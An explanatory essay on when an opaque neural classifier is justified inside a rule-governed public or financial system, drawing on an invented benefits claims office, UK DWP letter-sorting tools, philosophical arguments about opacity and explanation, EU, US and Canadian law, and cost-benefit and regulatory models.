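# When an Opaque Learned Component Is Justified in a Rule-Governed System

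## What it means to put an opaque component in a rule-governed system

A rule-governed system makes decisions in steps that follow explicit rules a person can read and check. Benefit administration and tax assessment largely work this way. Many such systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Designers usually add one because some step, such as recognising what a letter is about, is hard to write rules for. If the component is a large neural network, it is also opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when an organisation may use such a component in a rule-governed system, and on what conditions.

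An invented claims office, used here as the example, pays benefits to people who cannot work because of illness or injury. Its staff decide each claim by a written rule book, which sets the documents the claimant must send, the deadlines and the amount the office pays. But claimants write letters in their own words, so before the staff can apply any rule, a trained model assigns each letter a category, such as new claim, change of address or appeal. If the model labels an appeal as a change of address, the letter goes to a queue without a deadline, and the claimant may lose her right to appeal even though the staff applied every rule correctly.

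The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real system similar to the one in the invented office. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record from November 2025, describes two tools that process about 25,000 scanned documents a day. These documents are "whitemail", post for which DWP has no automatic handling rules, which is broadly everything except its own forms. One tool flags people who may need urgent help, under headings such as domestic abuse or suicide and self-harm. The other assigns each remaining letter one of nine themes so that staff can send it to the right benefit team. Neither tool decides entitlement, and staff review the flagged letters before anyone acts. The label matters more in the invented office because the rules treat it as fact.

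*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems into five types. It separates two types only where a technical difference changes what an official, an auditor or a citizen can do. In hand-coded systems, people write the decision rules. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect the result. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression whose coefficients auditors can read. Black-box systems learn logic that even experts struggle to inspect. General-purpose systems are black boxes trained for broad abilities, usually by an outside company, before being adapted to a task. Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings.

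The claims office combines two of these types by putting a black-box classifier inside a hand-coded system, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that many real systems mix layers in this way. DWP's model counts as general-purpose by their criterion, because Facebook AI built it and DWP adapted it without having controlled the original training. The distinctions also affect how far one can trust the literature, since a finding about "AI" in general may not hold for a letter classifier. In a review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, the same researchers found that 55% gave too little detail to tell which type of system they studied, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported.

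### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three reasons people call a system opaque. The first is secrecy, where the organisation could show how the system works but chooses not to. Disclosure would fix this. Computer Weekly covered complaints of secrecy about DWP after Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch each published a critical report in July 2025 on the department's use of AI in social security. The second is that the reader lacks the expertise to understand what the organisation discloses, though a programmer could explain ordinary source code to them. The third comes from the way learned models work, and neither disclosure nor a programmer's explanation removes it. The claims office could publish every weight in its classifier (the numbers set during training), and its own engineers would still struggle to say why it classified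 one letter as an appeal and another as a complaint.

Size contributes to this kind of opacity, and Burrell includes the scale of useful models in her account, but size alone does not produce it. The rule book might have thousands of rules, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but a clerk can still follow a single claim through it because only a few rules apply at each step. Lipton (2016) makes the same point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* about decision trees, which are branching series of questions. A tree may be huge while the path to any one answer stays short. A neural network has no such short path. Its weights interact nonlinearly, and the abstract properties it has learned to represent often do not map neatly onto individual weights, as Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

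Lipton also argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Written rules therefore make a system readable only if someone can follow them in practice.

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person as well as the system. Zednik borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to an agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain an output. In Zednik's example of a bank that scores loan applicants, the teller needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know what happens in between. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems whose relevant elements an agent cannot come to know with the time,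 money and computing power available. People need this stronger notion when they call a network opaque even to its makers. Since the limit is practical, better tools for analysing networks could move it.

### Mechanism, explanation and prediction

Suppose the claimant asks why the office treated her appeal as a change of address. She might want to see how the model works, or to get an explanation she can dispute. The office also wants to know beforehand which letters the model will get wrong. Discussions of transparency often treat these three aims as one.

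A large neural network fails two standards for seeing how a model works. The strictest standard Lipton considers, which he calls simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A weaker standard requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "patients with high blood pressure".

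A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account that a person or another program produces after the fact. Van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021) describe one way to build it in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*. A separate reasoning program receives the input and the model's answer, then uses background knowledge to construct a reason that would justify that answer for that input. They stress that this justification is unrelated to the model's inner workings. In the claims office, such a program might report that the letter mentions a new street, when the page layout had actually determined the classifier's answer. The claimant could dispute the stated reason, but the office couldn't be sure it was the real one. Lipton notes that human explanations have the same weakness, since people explain their decisions without revealing how their brains reached them.

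*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel to illustrate why predicting a failure matters more than explaining it afterwards. The paper then describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, so a simple curve with a single input predicts quite well when it will fail. For two others, nothing so simple works, and there may be no pattern to find. A buyer who compared averages would see no difference between the six, though only some of them allow the owner to keep the car at home on days when it is likely to fail.

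Imagine an office choosing between two letter classifiers that are equally opaque and equally accurate. One makes nearly all its mistakes on handwritten letters, while the other's mistakes follow no discernible pattern. The office can use the first model for everything except handwriting, which it sends to a clerk, but it can't divide the work this way with the second. Staff can predict where a model will fail without predicting every category it will assign, and a clerk who could easily do the latter would hardly need the model. One respondent in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly wondered what the point of a too predictable system would be. The researchers had asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most brought up predictability unprompted. The sample is small, and the finding concerns what people mean by understanding, not how well they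 can predict anything.

Even when a mechanism is readable, people may not foresee its consequences. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break. Anyone can predict what the rule will do with a given record, but the people who wrote it may not foresee that it could shut out women on maternity leave.

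Explanations can nevertheless help with prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a large language model's explanation of its own answer helped a second model predict the first one's answer to a related question. It did for every model evaluated. Because the predictor was a machine, the result shows that the explanations contain usable information but leaves open whether people can use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this with human users as well. Researchers in this area use "simulatability" to mean how well someone can predict outputs with the help of explanations. Lipton's sense of the term is far more demanding, since it requires working through the model by hand.

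### How supervised training works

The office's classifier comes from supervised training, which adjusts a model until it reproduces the correct outputs in a set of labelled examples. Experienced clerks read old letters and record the right category for each. An engineer sets some of these labelled letters aside for later testing and uses the rest for training.

A program turns each training letter into numbers, passes them through the network and obtains a probability for every category. The weights may be arbitrary at the start, or they may come from earlier training on other text, in which case the procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. An error measure then compares the probabilities with the clerk's label. For categories the usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which for a single letter is

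L = −ln p(correct category).

If the model gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. For every weight w the program works out how the loss would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many batches of letters until further passes bring little improvement. The engineers chose the form of the network, the learning procedure and the examples. They did not choose the final weights, and Zednik traces the characteristic opacity of learned systems to this limited influence.

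Finally, the engineer tests the finished model on the letters set aside and counts how often its category matches the clerk's. Because the model was not trained on these letters, the count estimates its accuracy on new letters, provided they are of the same kind. Lipton observes that engineers typically divide one collection at random into training and test data, so both sets share the collection's peculiarities. He cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that had kept them alive. The clerks' labels can cause a similar problem in the claims office. If the clerks habitually mistook angry appeals for complaints,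 the model will learn the same mistake and the test will count it as correct.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a reward that depends on the results, without being given the correct answers. Training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. A classifier trained this way might receive a reward whenever a case closes without a dispute, which is a poor guide to whether the category was right.

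DWP used a model already trained on labelled pairs of sentences to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. To sort a letter, the software turns each theme into a sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence follows from the letter. This technique, zero-shot classification, needs no labelled letters for training, so confidence in the tool has to come from testing. DWP reports that its developers tested the tool on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and that staff then reviewed the outputs daily in a controlled live environment. Two real letters can show very little about how the tool handles such varied post, so the daily review is the more informative check. DWP also considered sorting the letters using text patterns written by hand, but its record gives no figures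 to show whether the learned model works better.

### Where the component sits

How much a reader of the rules can verify depends on what the rules do with the model's output. In the claims office, the model determines whether a letter is an appeal, and the rules say what follows if it is. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* is a plainer case, a tool that extracts the address and reference number from returned post. van Bekkum and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a learned model turns raw data into symbols and a reasoning system works from those symbols. One of their examples is a program that adds handwritten numbers by first recognising the digits and then doing the sum, which proved more robust than training a network to go from image to total in one step. In such systems, a reader can verify that the decision follows from the category, but can't use the rules to check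 the category itself. A clerk who opens the letter can often judge the category without knowing anything about the model, but can't check a forecast this way, such as the chance that a claimant will return to work within a year.

Alternatively, the component may propose an action that the rules check before it takes effect. The model might draft an award, and the rules might then reject any sum above the legal maximum or any payment without a medical certificate. A reader can verify that every award the office pays meets these rules. The rules can't determine which of the permitted awards is right, so looser rules leave more of the decision to the model.

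In a third arrangement, the model ranks options for a search. van Bekkum and colleagues place AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, among systems in which a learned evaluation guides a search through possible moves, and they mention theorem provers with learned search strategies. If the prover accepts only steps that its logic allows, bad guidance can waste time or cause it to miss a proof, but cannot make it accept an invalid one. A reader can verify the result without trusting the ranking, but cannot verify that the search missed nothing better unless it examined every option. The same problem is more serious in queues of people. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* flags messages from claimants that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer them sooner. Staff may follow every rule in handling the messages they open while an urgent one that the tool missed waits its turn.

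The component has the most freedom when it decides cases that the rules do not cover. For example, the claims office might let its model grant or refuse claims for illnesses that the rule book never mentions. A reader could then verify only that no rule applied and that the case rightly went to the model, because there would be nothing to read that explains the decision itself. DWP's whitemail tools similarly handle post that has no handling rules, but DWP limits them to labels and flags and leaves decisions to staff.

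Each arrangement leaves part of the outcome to a step that nobody can follow. Anyone who runs such an office has to ask when that is worth accepting, since a transparent model or a longer rule book might do the same work as well or nearly as well. If the office keeps the model, it needs to know whether more or better examples in supervised training only raise the share of letters in the right queue, or can also make the remaining errors fall where clerks expect them. Some letters will still go astray despite the training, the testing and the surrounding rules. The question of residual risk is how many will, how serious those errors will be, and who will bear the consequences.

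## Arguments about whether opacity can be acceptable

Defenders of opaque components, few of whom think opacity is good in itself, argue that an organisation can have enough evidence to trust a model whose workings nobody can follow. Some critics reply that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Others argue that the people affected deserve reasons as well as reliable results.

### Proven benefit and reliable processes

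Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to defend opaque models. He argues that doctors may responsibly use a treatment that careful studies have shown to help, even if nobody knows the mechanism, and that researchers can study an opaque model just as carefully. London concludes that opacity alone is no reason to reject a model that has proved accurate and reliable at a defined task, and that patients may get worse care if hospitals prefer a less accurate model because they can explain it.

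The comparison is weaker where drug trials and classifier tests measure different things. A drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who did not, so it measures the benefit of giving it. The usual test of a classifier only compares its answers with recorded ones, which is why the pneumonia model could pass and still misdirect care. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites another medical case, a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word indicated the type of X-ray equipment rather than anything about the medical content.

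London's argument would cover the claims office only if the office ran something closer to a trial. It could sort some of the post with the model and some by hand, then compare how many appeals reached the right queue before their deadline. The office could do this without understanding the model.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma generalize the argument in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Evidence that an algorithm is reliable can come from checks on the software, tests of its robustness, its history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. People can gather this evidence without tracing how the algorithm gets from an input to an output, so they can have good grounds for trusting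 an opaque algorithm. Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that a doctor should simply act on the output, because treatment decisions also involve values.

Reliabilists face what epistemologists call the generality problem. Any process belongs to many types, and its reliability depends on which type one considers. Suppose the office's classifier labels 98% of all letters correctly, but only 80% of those from people writing in a second language. A clerk holding one of these letters would be wrong to rely on the higher figure. The office could test narrower groups, but each would contain fewer letters, and it can only test the groups it has thought of. Trusting a process therefore requires some knowledge of where it fails, even if not of how it works.

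### The comparison with experts

People often rely on reasoning they can't follow when it comes from an expert. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, defends opaque AI on this basis. A tenant can reasonably trust a structural engineer without having the training to follow the engineer's reasoning, because institutions exist to verify who is an expert. If institutions could verify an opaque model in a similar way, people could reasonably rely on it too. On this view, transparency matters mainly as a sign that something is trustworthy, and other signs might serve as well.

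Ross adapts her conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig. He argued in 1985 that a layperson can rationally defer to an expert's inquiry when she has not carried it out herself, is unable to, and can't judge the evidence. For an opaque model, Ross requires that neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the intended scale, and that transparent models could not practically do it. She also requires that nobody can explain the model satisfactorily in the time available. An organisation that could explain its model but won't pay for the work fails this last condition. Ross accepts that her conditions exclude many opaque systems already in use. They would exclude the claims office's classifier if clerks had been sorting the same volume of post by hand until last year.

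Some safeguards for human expertise transfer easily to models. A medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, and a regulator could likewise certify a model for one task and withdraw the certificate if it performs poorly. Ross cites the standards that bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers are developing as something like credentials.

A track record is harder to reproduce, because professional institutions earned trust over a long history, while opaque AI has a short and uneven one. Ross tentatively suggests counting training epochs in place of years. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, so a hundred epochs show the classifier the same letters a hundred times, whereas a doctor keeps seeing new patients. Only new cases could give a model a comparable record, and a substantial update would put part of that record in doubt.

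Laypeople also rely on agreement among experts. Ross proposes training several models with different designs and different data, then checking whether they agree. If three models each get 5% of letters wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one letter in 8,000 (0.05³ = 0.000125). But if all three learned from clerks who mistook angry appeals for complaints, they could all be wrong about as many as one letter in 20, and the office would take their agreement as confirmation.

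The comparison between opaque models and human experts is weakest on who can check the reasoning. An engineer's calculations are opaque to the tenant, but another engineer can go through them line by line. Examiners can judge a candidate's reasoning as well as her answers, and colleagues can later do the same for her work. A deep network is opaque even to its makers, so anyone who certifies it has to rely much more on its behaviour. An expert can also recognise that a case lies outside her field and send it elsewhere, which a model can do only if its designers have given it a way to abstain. These differences matter more for forecasts that nobody can check for years than for sorting letters.

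Ross turns her argument into a procedure. An organisation first asks whether the context is ethically significant. If it isn't, opacity raises no ethical concern. If it is, the organisation asks whether a transparent process could do the task equally well, counting fairness as well as accuracy and efficiency. If no such process exists, it asks whether the benefit of success exceeds both the loss from failure and the loss from not doing the task. The final comparison is puzzling, because a large loss from leaving a task undone is normally a reason to do it. A clearer test would compare the expected results of using the opaque model with those of the best alternative, which may be doing nothing.

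The philosopher Scott Robbins would keep opaque AI out of morally sensitive contexts because people need assurance that decisions in those contexts are not based on inappropriate considerations. Ross replies that a ban also has drawbacks, for instance if an opaque model could give better warnings of extreme weather. Her reply is strongest where no readable method performs nearly as well.

### Who has to show that opacity is necessary

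Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that this situation arises often. She argues that opaque models can do harm in high-stakes decisions because their faults are hard to find and officials struggle to combine their output with facts the models leave out. In her view, post-hoc explanations don't solve the problem, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be a transparent model that could replace the original. She adds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, a claim that depends on measured comparisons. She concludes that the burden of proof should fall on organisations that use an opaque model rather than on the people it affects.

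One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could understand the model if the company published it. The example is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against neural networks. It also supports her point about incentives, since a prisoner can spend years in jail because of a mistake in a score while the company that sold it loses nothing.

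Rudin offers two possible rules. The stricter one would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. The weaker one would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Outsiders could then judge whether any gain in accuracy was worth the opacity, and the organisation would have to try an interpretable method before rejecting it.

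Both rules depend on a search for a transparent alternative, but a team that finds no good one may not have looked well enough. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts with the right training. A company that wants to sell its black box also has a reason to build a weak transparent model for comparison, though Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. Regulators would have to define equal performance too, since a transparent model might match the opaque one overall while missing more appeals.

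Rudin concedes that a broad ban could discourage companies from projects that would benefit society. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, although she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Free-text letters are quite different from the structured data on which her case is strongest, so her weaker rule suits the claims office better. That rule would have required DWP to report the accuracy of the hand-written text patterns it considered.

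### The charge of a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics expect more transparency from machines than from people. Human decision-makers are also opaque, yet people accept a practical reason, such as a missed deadline, when an official explains a refusal. Zerilli and colleagues think a similar explanation should be enough from a machine. Ross reports their conclusion that much proposed regulation would demand more transparency than is normal or necessary.

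In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh agree that there may be a double standard but defend it. Some features of the claims office support their view. A clerk's bad habit affects only her share of the post, and her colleagues probably have different habits, whereas a model that handles all the post repeats the same fault in every similar letter. A supervisor can also question the clerk and hold her to her answer. If she says she rejected a form because it had no date, the supervisor can expect her to accept the same form with a date on it. A post-hoc explanation of a model doesn't justify that kind of expectation until someone tests it.

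These differences justify closer scrutiny of the model, but the office can scrutinize it without being able to read its mechanism. It could test the model on thousands of letters, which no clerk would have the patience for. Zerilli and colleagues' argument therefore works well against a demand for full transparency made merely because the decision-maker is a machine, but it is weaker against the view that the office should know more about a model that sorts every letter than about any single clerk.

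### Reasons owed to the people affected

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions with power over people owe them the ability to look after their interests within those institutions. People need to know how to meet the rules, when to object and whom to hold responsible, and they can't know this without explanations of the rules and of how the institution applied them. Institutions therefore owe people these explanations, however accurate the model is. On this view, the claimant whose appeal went to the wrong queue has a complaint even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did.

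When a classifier puts a letter in the wrong category, the person who sent it arguably needs a remedy more than an explanation. If the office writes to say that it has recorded a change of address, she can reply that she sent an appeal, and a clerk can read the letter again. She doesn't need to know why the classifier went wrong. But to contest a forecast, such as a prediction that she would return to work within a year, she would have to know what had counted against her.

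Lawmakers and courts have made parts of this idea legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether an explanation under the regulation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice answered part of that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

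If the ruling applied to the claims office, the rule book would explain why a change of address doesn't stop the clock on an appeal, but not why the classifier treated the claimant's letter as a change of address. The office could investigate that by altering the letter and running it through the classifier again, without understanding the weights. The duty to explain would therefore cover the classifier but wouldn't require it to be transparent. Rudin warns that explanations of this kind have a weakness. A lender might tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, but the smallest change that matters can differ from one applicant to another.

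Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires less detail about the model. It entitles people to an explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision, and a readable rule layer can supply much of this. But the right covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list, and the Act's recitals give sorting incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task that may not count as high-risk. The claims office's classifier could therefore fall outside Article 86 even though its mistakes can deprive someone of an appeal. The Act's original start date was August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so people may not be able to rely on the article before then.

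Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, though the lender need not explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. Citing a readable rule that declines everyone below a certain score therefore does not meet the duty, because the lender must identify the factors behind the score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. This guidance interprets the law, so withdrawing it would not remove the duty.

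An organisation may owe an explanation that it cannot give. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision often emerges from a chain of models, data sources and business rules controlled by different companies. The organisation's logs may record a hosted model's inputs and outputs but omit the model's version or the threshold that determined the result. If the supplier has since updated the model, the decision may be impossible to reconstruct. Careful records would solve this without making the model easier to interpret, but an organisation that buys its model would need to secure them by contract.

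*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), addresses opacity without giving customers a right to reasons. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Institutions rate each model's risk before any controls, taking into account its complexity, autonomy and impact on customers. Higher-rated models receive more intensive review and monitoring. The explanation an institution needs depends on the model's purpose and possible effects, and for "black box approaches" OSFI wants institutions to consider alternative controls. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach. OSFI said more about explainability in the final version than in the draft because institutions had asked for it.

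Readable rules around a model can help an institution meet OSFI's guideline, for instance by limiting where staff may use the model's output. They can't replace the independent review, which examines the model itself, including its data, performance and explainability. OSFI also allows an institution to approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if those responsible for the model justify using it anyway. This is far more permissive than Rudin's proposals. An institution must give a clear rationale for a new model, but the guideline doesn't generally require it to compare the model with a transparent one. The guideline defines model risk mainly as financial or reputational harm to the institution, so an error that seriously harms a customer but barely affects the bank might get less attention than the customer would want.

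### Disclosure by degrees

These laws already separate what an organisation tells a customer from what it shows a court or regulator. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that once disclosure can vary by audience, far less opacity is justified than people commonly assume. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another has different interests and can hide what they do. The paper treats the public as the principal and the decision-making organisation as its agent. The organisation may say that disclosure would let people game the system or would reveal trade secrets, when its real aim is to hide a careless or biased design, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what to disclose.

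Cofone and Strandburg would start with the error profile, meaning the rate of each type of error, both overall and for groups within the population. Suppose the claims office receives 10,000 letters, 500 of them appeals, and its classifier misses 50 appeals and wrongly labels 50 other letters as appeals. The classifier is 99% accurate but misses one appeal in ten. Disclosing that figure wouldn't help claimants cheat or competitors copy the model. If the errors fell mainly on one group, or mostly saved the office work, the office would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. Failure to produce a reasonable error profile would itself count against the organisation.

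Further details could go to the public, an auditor, an expert agency, or a court under a confidentiality order. Gaming is a serious objection to publishing a detail only if the model imperfectly measures what it is meant to detect and people can easily change the relevant feature to improve their result without becoming more eligible. A claimant can't change her age, so the office could safely reveal that its model uses age. In the invented office, people have little reason to disguise other letters as appeals, so gaming would be a weak reason for secrecy.

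Most of Cofone and Strandburg's article concerns deliberate secrecy, and its conclusion is less sweeping for models that nobody can read. They argue that an organisation chooses how opaque its model will be, that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that an organisation can usefully disclose the errors, data and objectives of even an inscrutable model. An error profile would show the claims office how many appeals it loses and whose they are, but not why it lost a particular claimant's appeal. Graded disclosure can help the public hold the office to account, but it does not give claimants the reasons Vredenburgh thinks they are owed.

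Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge weaknesses in the scheme. Auditors and agencies are agents too and may serve their own interests, and they need to understand both the technology and the field in which the organisation uses it. Error rates may also be unknown because nobody has established the right answers. In that case Cofone and Strandburg would compare outcomes between groups, which can justify an inquiry but can't show that the model is at fault. They also accept that a secret model is sometimes the best option, when a model that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess analyse mathematically how much a regulator should restrict a lending model that the lender understands better than the regulator does.

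Better evidence would remove some of these disagreements. London and Rudin could both accept a trial showing that a readable classifier loses no more appeals than an opaque one, and neither would then have a reason to prefer the opaque one. The choice is harder if the opaque classifier saves 20 appeals a year that the readable one would lose, but only the readable one lets the office tell each claimant why it sorted her letter as it did. London's argument gives weight to the 20 appeals and Vredenburgh's to the explanations, but neither shows how to weigh one against the other. Ross thinks no universal measure exists for such comparisons, so someone has to argue for the weights case by case.

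## Formal models of when opacity is worth its cost

The choice between an opaque model and a readable one depends partly on a calculation. The opaque model is justified if fewer of its errors reach the people affected, and if the harm this prevents outweighs the extra monitoring and the extra risk of a large failure. Errors that staff catch in time do little harm, so the more accurate model can still be the worse choice if more of its errors go uncaught.

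### A break-even test

An organisation that makes N decisions a year should, on this test, keep the opaque component if

N × c × [eT(1 − dT) − eO(1 − dO)] > K + qL.

T marks the transparent model and O the opaque one. A model's error rate is e, and d is the share of its errors that people or checks catch before they do harm, so e(1 − d) is the rate of uncaught errors. The average cost of an uncaught error is c. On the right-hand side, K is the yearly cost of monitoring the opaque model, q is the yearly chance of a large failure, and L is the cost of that failure. Transparent models also need monitoring and sometimes fail badly, so K and q should include only what the opaque model adds.

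In an example with invented numbers, the claims office sorts 100,000 letters a year, and each uncaught error costs $200. The transparent model missorts 6% of letters and the opaque one 4%. Clerks catch half of the transparent model's errors, because they can see what it relied on, but only a fifth of the opaque model's. This leaves 3,000 uncaught errors a year with the transparent model and 3,200 with the opaque one. The opaque model therefore costs the office $40,000 a year more, even before monitoring costs, although it is more accurate.

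If clerks caught 40% of the opaque model's errors, only 2,400 would get through and the office would gain $120,000. Monitoring would cost $50,000 a year, leaving $70,000. Suppose a large failure, such as an update that misfiles every appeal for weeks, would cost $5 million. The opaque model would then be worth using only if the yearly chance of such a failure were below 1.4%.

In this example, doubling the share of errors that clerks catch is worth as much as cutting the opaque model's error rate from 4% to 3%. An office that can't make its model more accurate may still gain by making the mistakes easier to spot, and supervised training can sometimes help with that. A smaller office, with 20,000 letters a year, would gain only $24,000 from the same improvement, which is less than the cost of monitoring.

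The office can count its letters and measure both error rates on letters that clerks have labelled, subject to the clerks' own mistakes. The catch rates are harder to estimate because an error that nobody noticed leaves no record. To find such errors, the office would have to recheck a random sample of finished cases, and a small sample would give too imprecise an estimate. With 1,000 letters from each model, the difference between the two rates of uncaught error would be uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way. That margin is worth about $280,000 a year, more than twice the gain in the example.

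The chance of a large failure is harder still to estimate. Ten years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%, and few offices keep the same model for ten years. Experience alone therefore can't show that q is below 1.4%. It may be easier to reduce L, for instance with a fallback that sends all post to clerks whenever the number of appeals suddenly drops. If that cut the cost of a large failure to $1 million, the opaque model would be worth using as long as the yearly chance of one was below 7%.

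The cost of an error, c, is an average over very different mistakes. A misfiled complaint may cause a week's delay, while a misfiled appeal may cause someone to lose her benefits. If the opaque model's errors fall more often on appeals, its c should be higher than the transparent model's, but the formula uses the same c for both.

The formula leaves out some values. Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people reasons, but the formula counts an explanation only when it helps someone catch an error. The formula also ignores who is harmed, so 2,400 errors count the same whether they fall evenly or mostly on people writing in a second language. The office could treat such values as conditions, first rejecting any model for which it can't give the reasons the law requires, then using the formula to choose among the rest.

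A company that decides for itself whether to use an opaque model may also leave harm to other people out of its calculation. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) describes a firm deciding which customers to target with its marketing. For each type of model, the manager subtracts the expected regulatory penalty from the short-term profit and adds long-term benefits such as a better reputation. The black box earns more in the short term but carries a higher expected penalty. Harm to a customer counts only if it leads to a penalty or loses the firm business, so the result depends on what regulators can detect.

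### A regulator who cannot read the model

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse what a regulator should do when an organisation it oversees has different aims and uses a model too complex for the regulator to read. In their main example, a lender wants to predict as accurately as possible who will repay. The regulator also has another aim, such as a smaller gap between ethnic groups or a score that still works in a recession.

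The lender can build a score of any complexity. In the version the economists solve, the regulator knows how borrowers' records relate to repayment and which score it would prefer, but it sees only a summary of the lender's score, a linear regression of the score on a few variables. The summary might show how much the score falls on average with each past default, but it leaves out any effect that depends on a combination of variables.

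The regulator can either allow only scores simple enough for the summary to describe completely, which lets it dictate the whole score, or allow any score and dictate only the summary. Under the second policy, the lender must match the required summary but chooses the rest of the score as it prefers.

Under the first policy, the regulator loses whatever a simple score can't express of its own ideal. Under the second, it loses whatever the summary misses of its disagreement with the lender. Write fL for the lender's ideal score, fR for the regulator's, x for the few variables in the summary and β for the weights on them. The regulator should allow complex scores if

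min E[(fL − fR − x′β)²] < min E[(fR − x′β)²],

where E is an average over borrowers and each side uses the weights β that make it smallest. Full transparency is optimal only when the regulator's ideal score is easier to describe simply than its disagreement with the lender. That usually requires a very large disagreement, or an ideal that a simple score captures almost perfectly.

Some conflicts disappear when the model is complex enough. Suppose a vendor builds a screening tool for its own sample of patients, and a hospital has a different mix. If patients with the same records have the same risk in both groups, the best prediction for each patient is also the same, and a flexible model can make it. A simple model must trade accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others, so the best simple model depends on the mix of patients. This result assumes plenty of data and that every kind of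 patient the hospital treats also appears in the vendor's sample.

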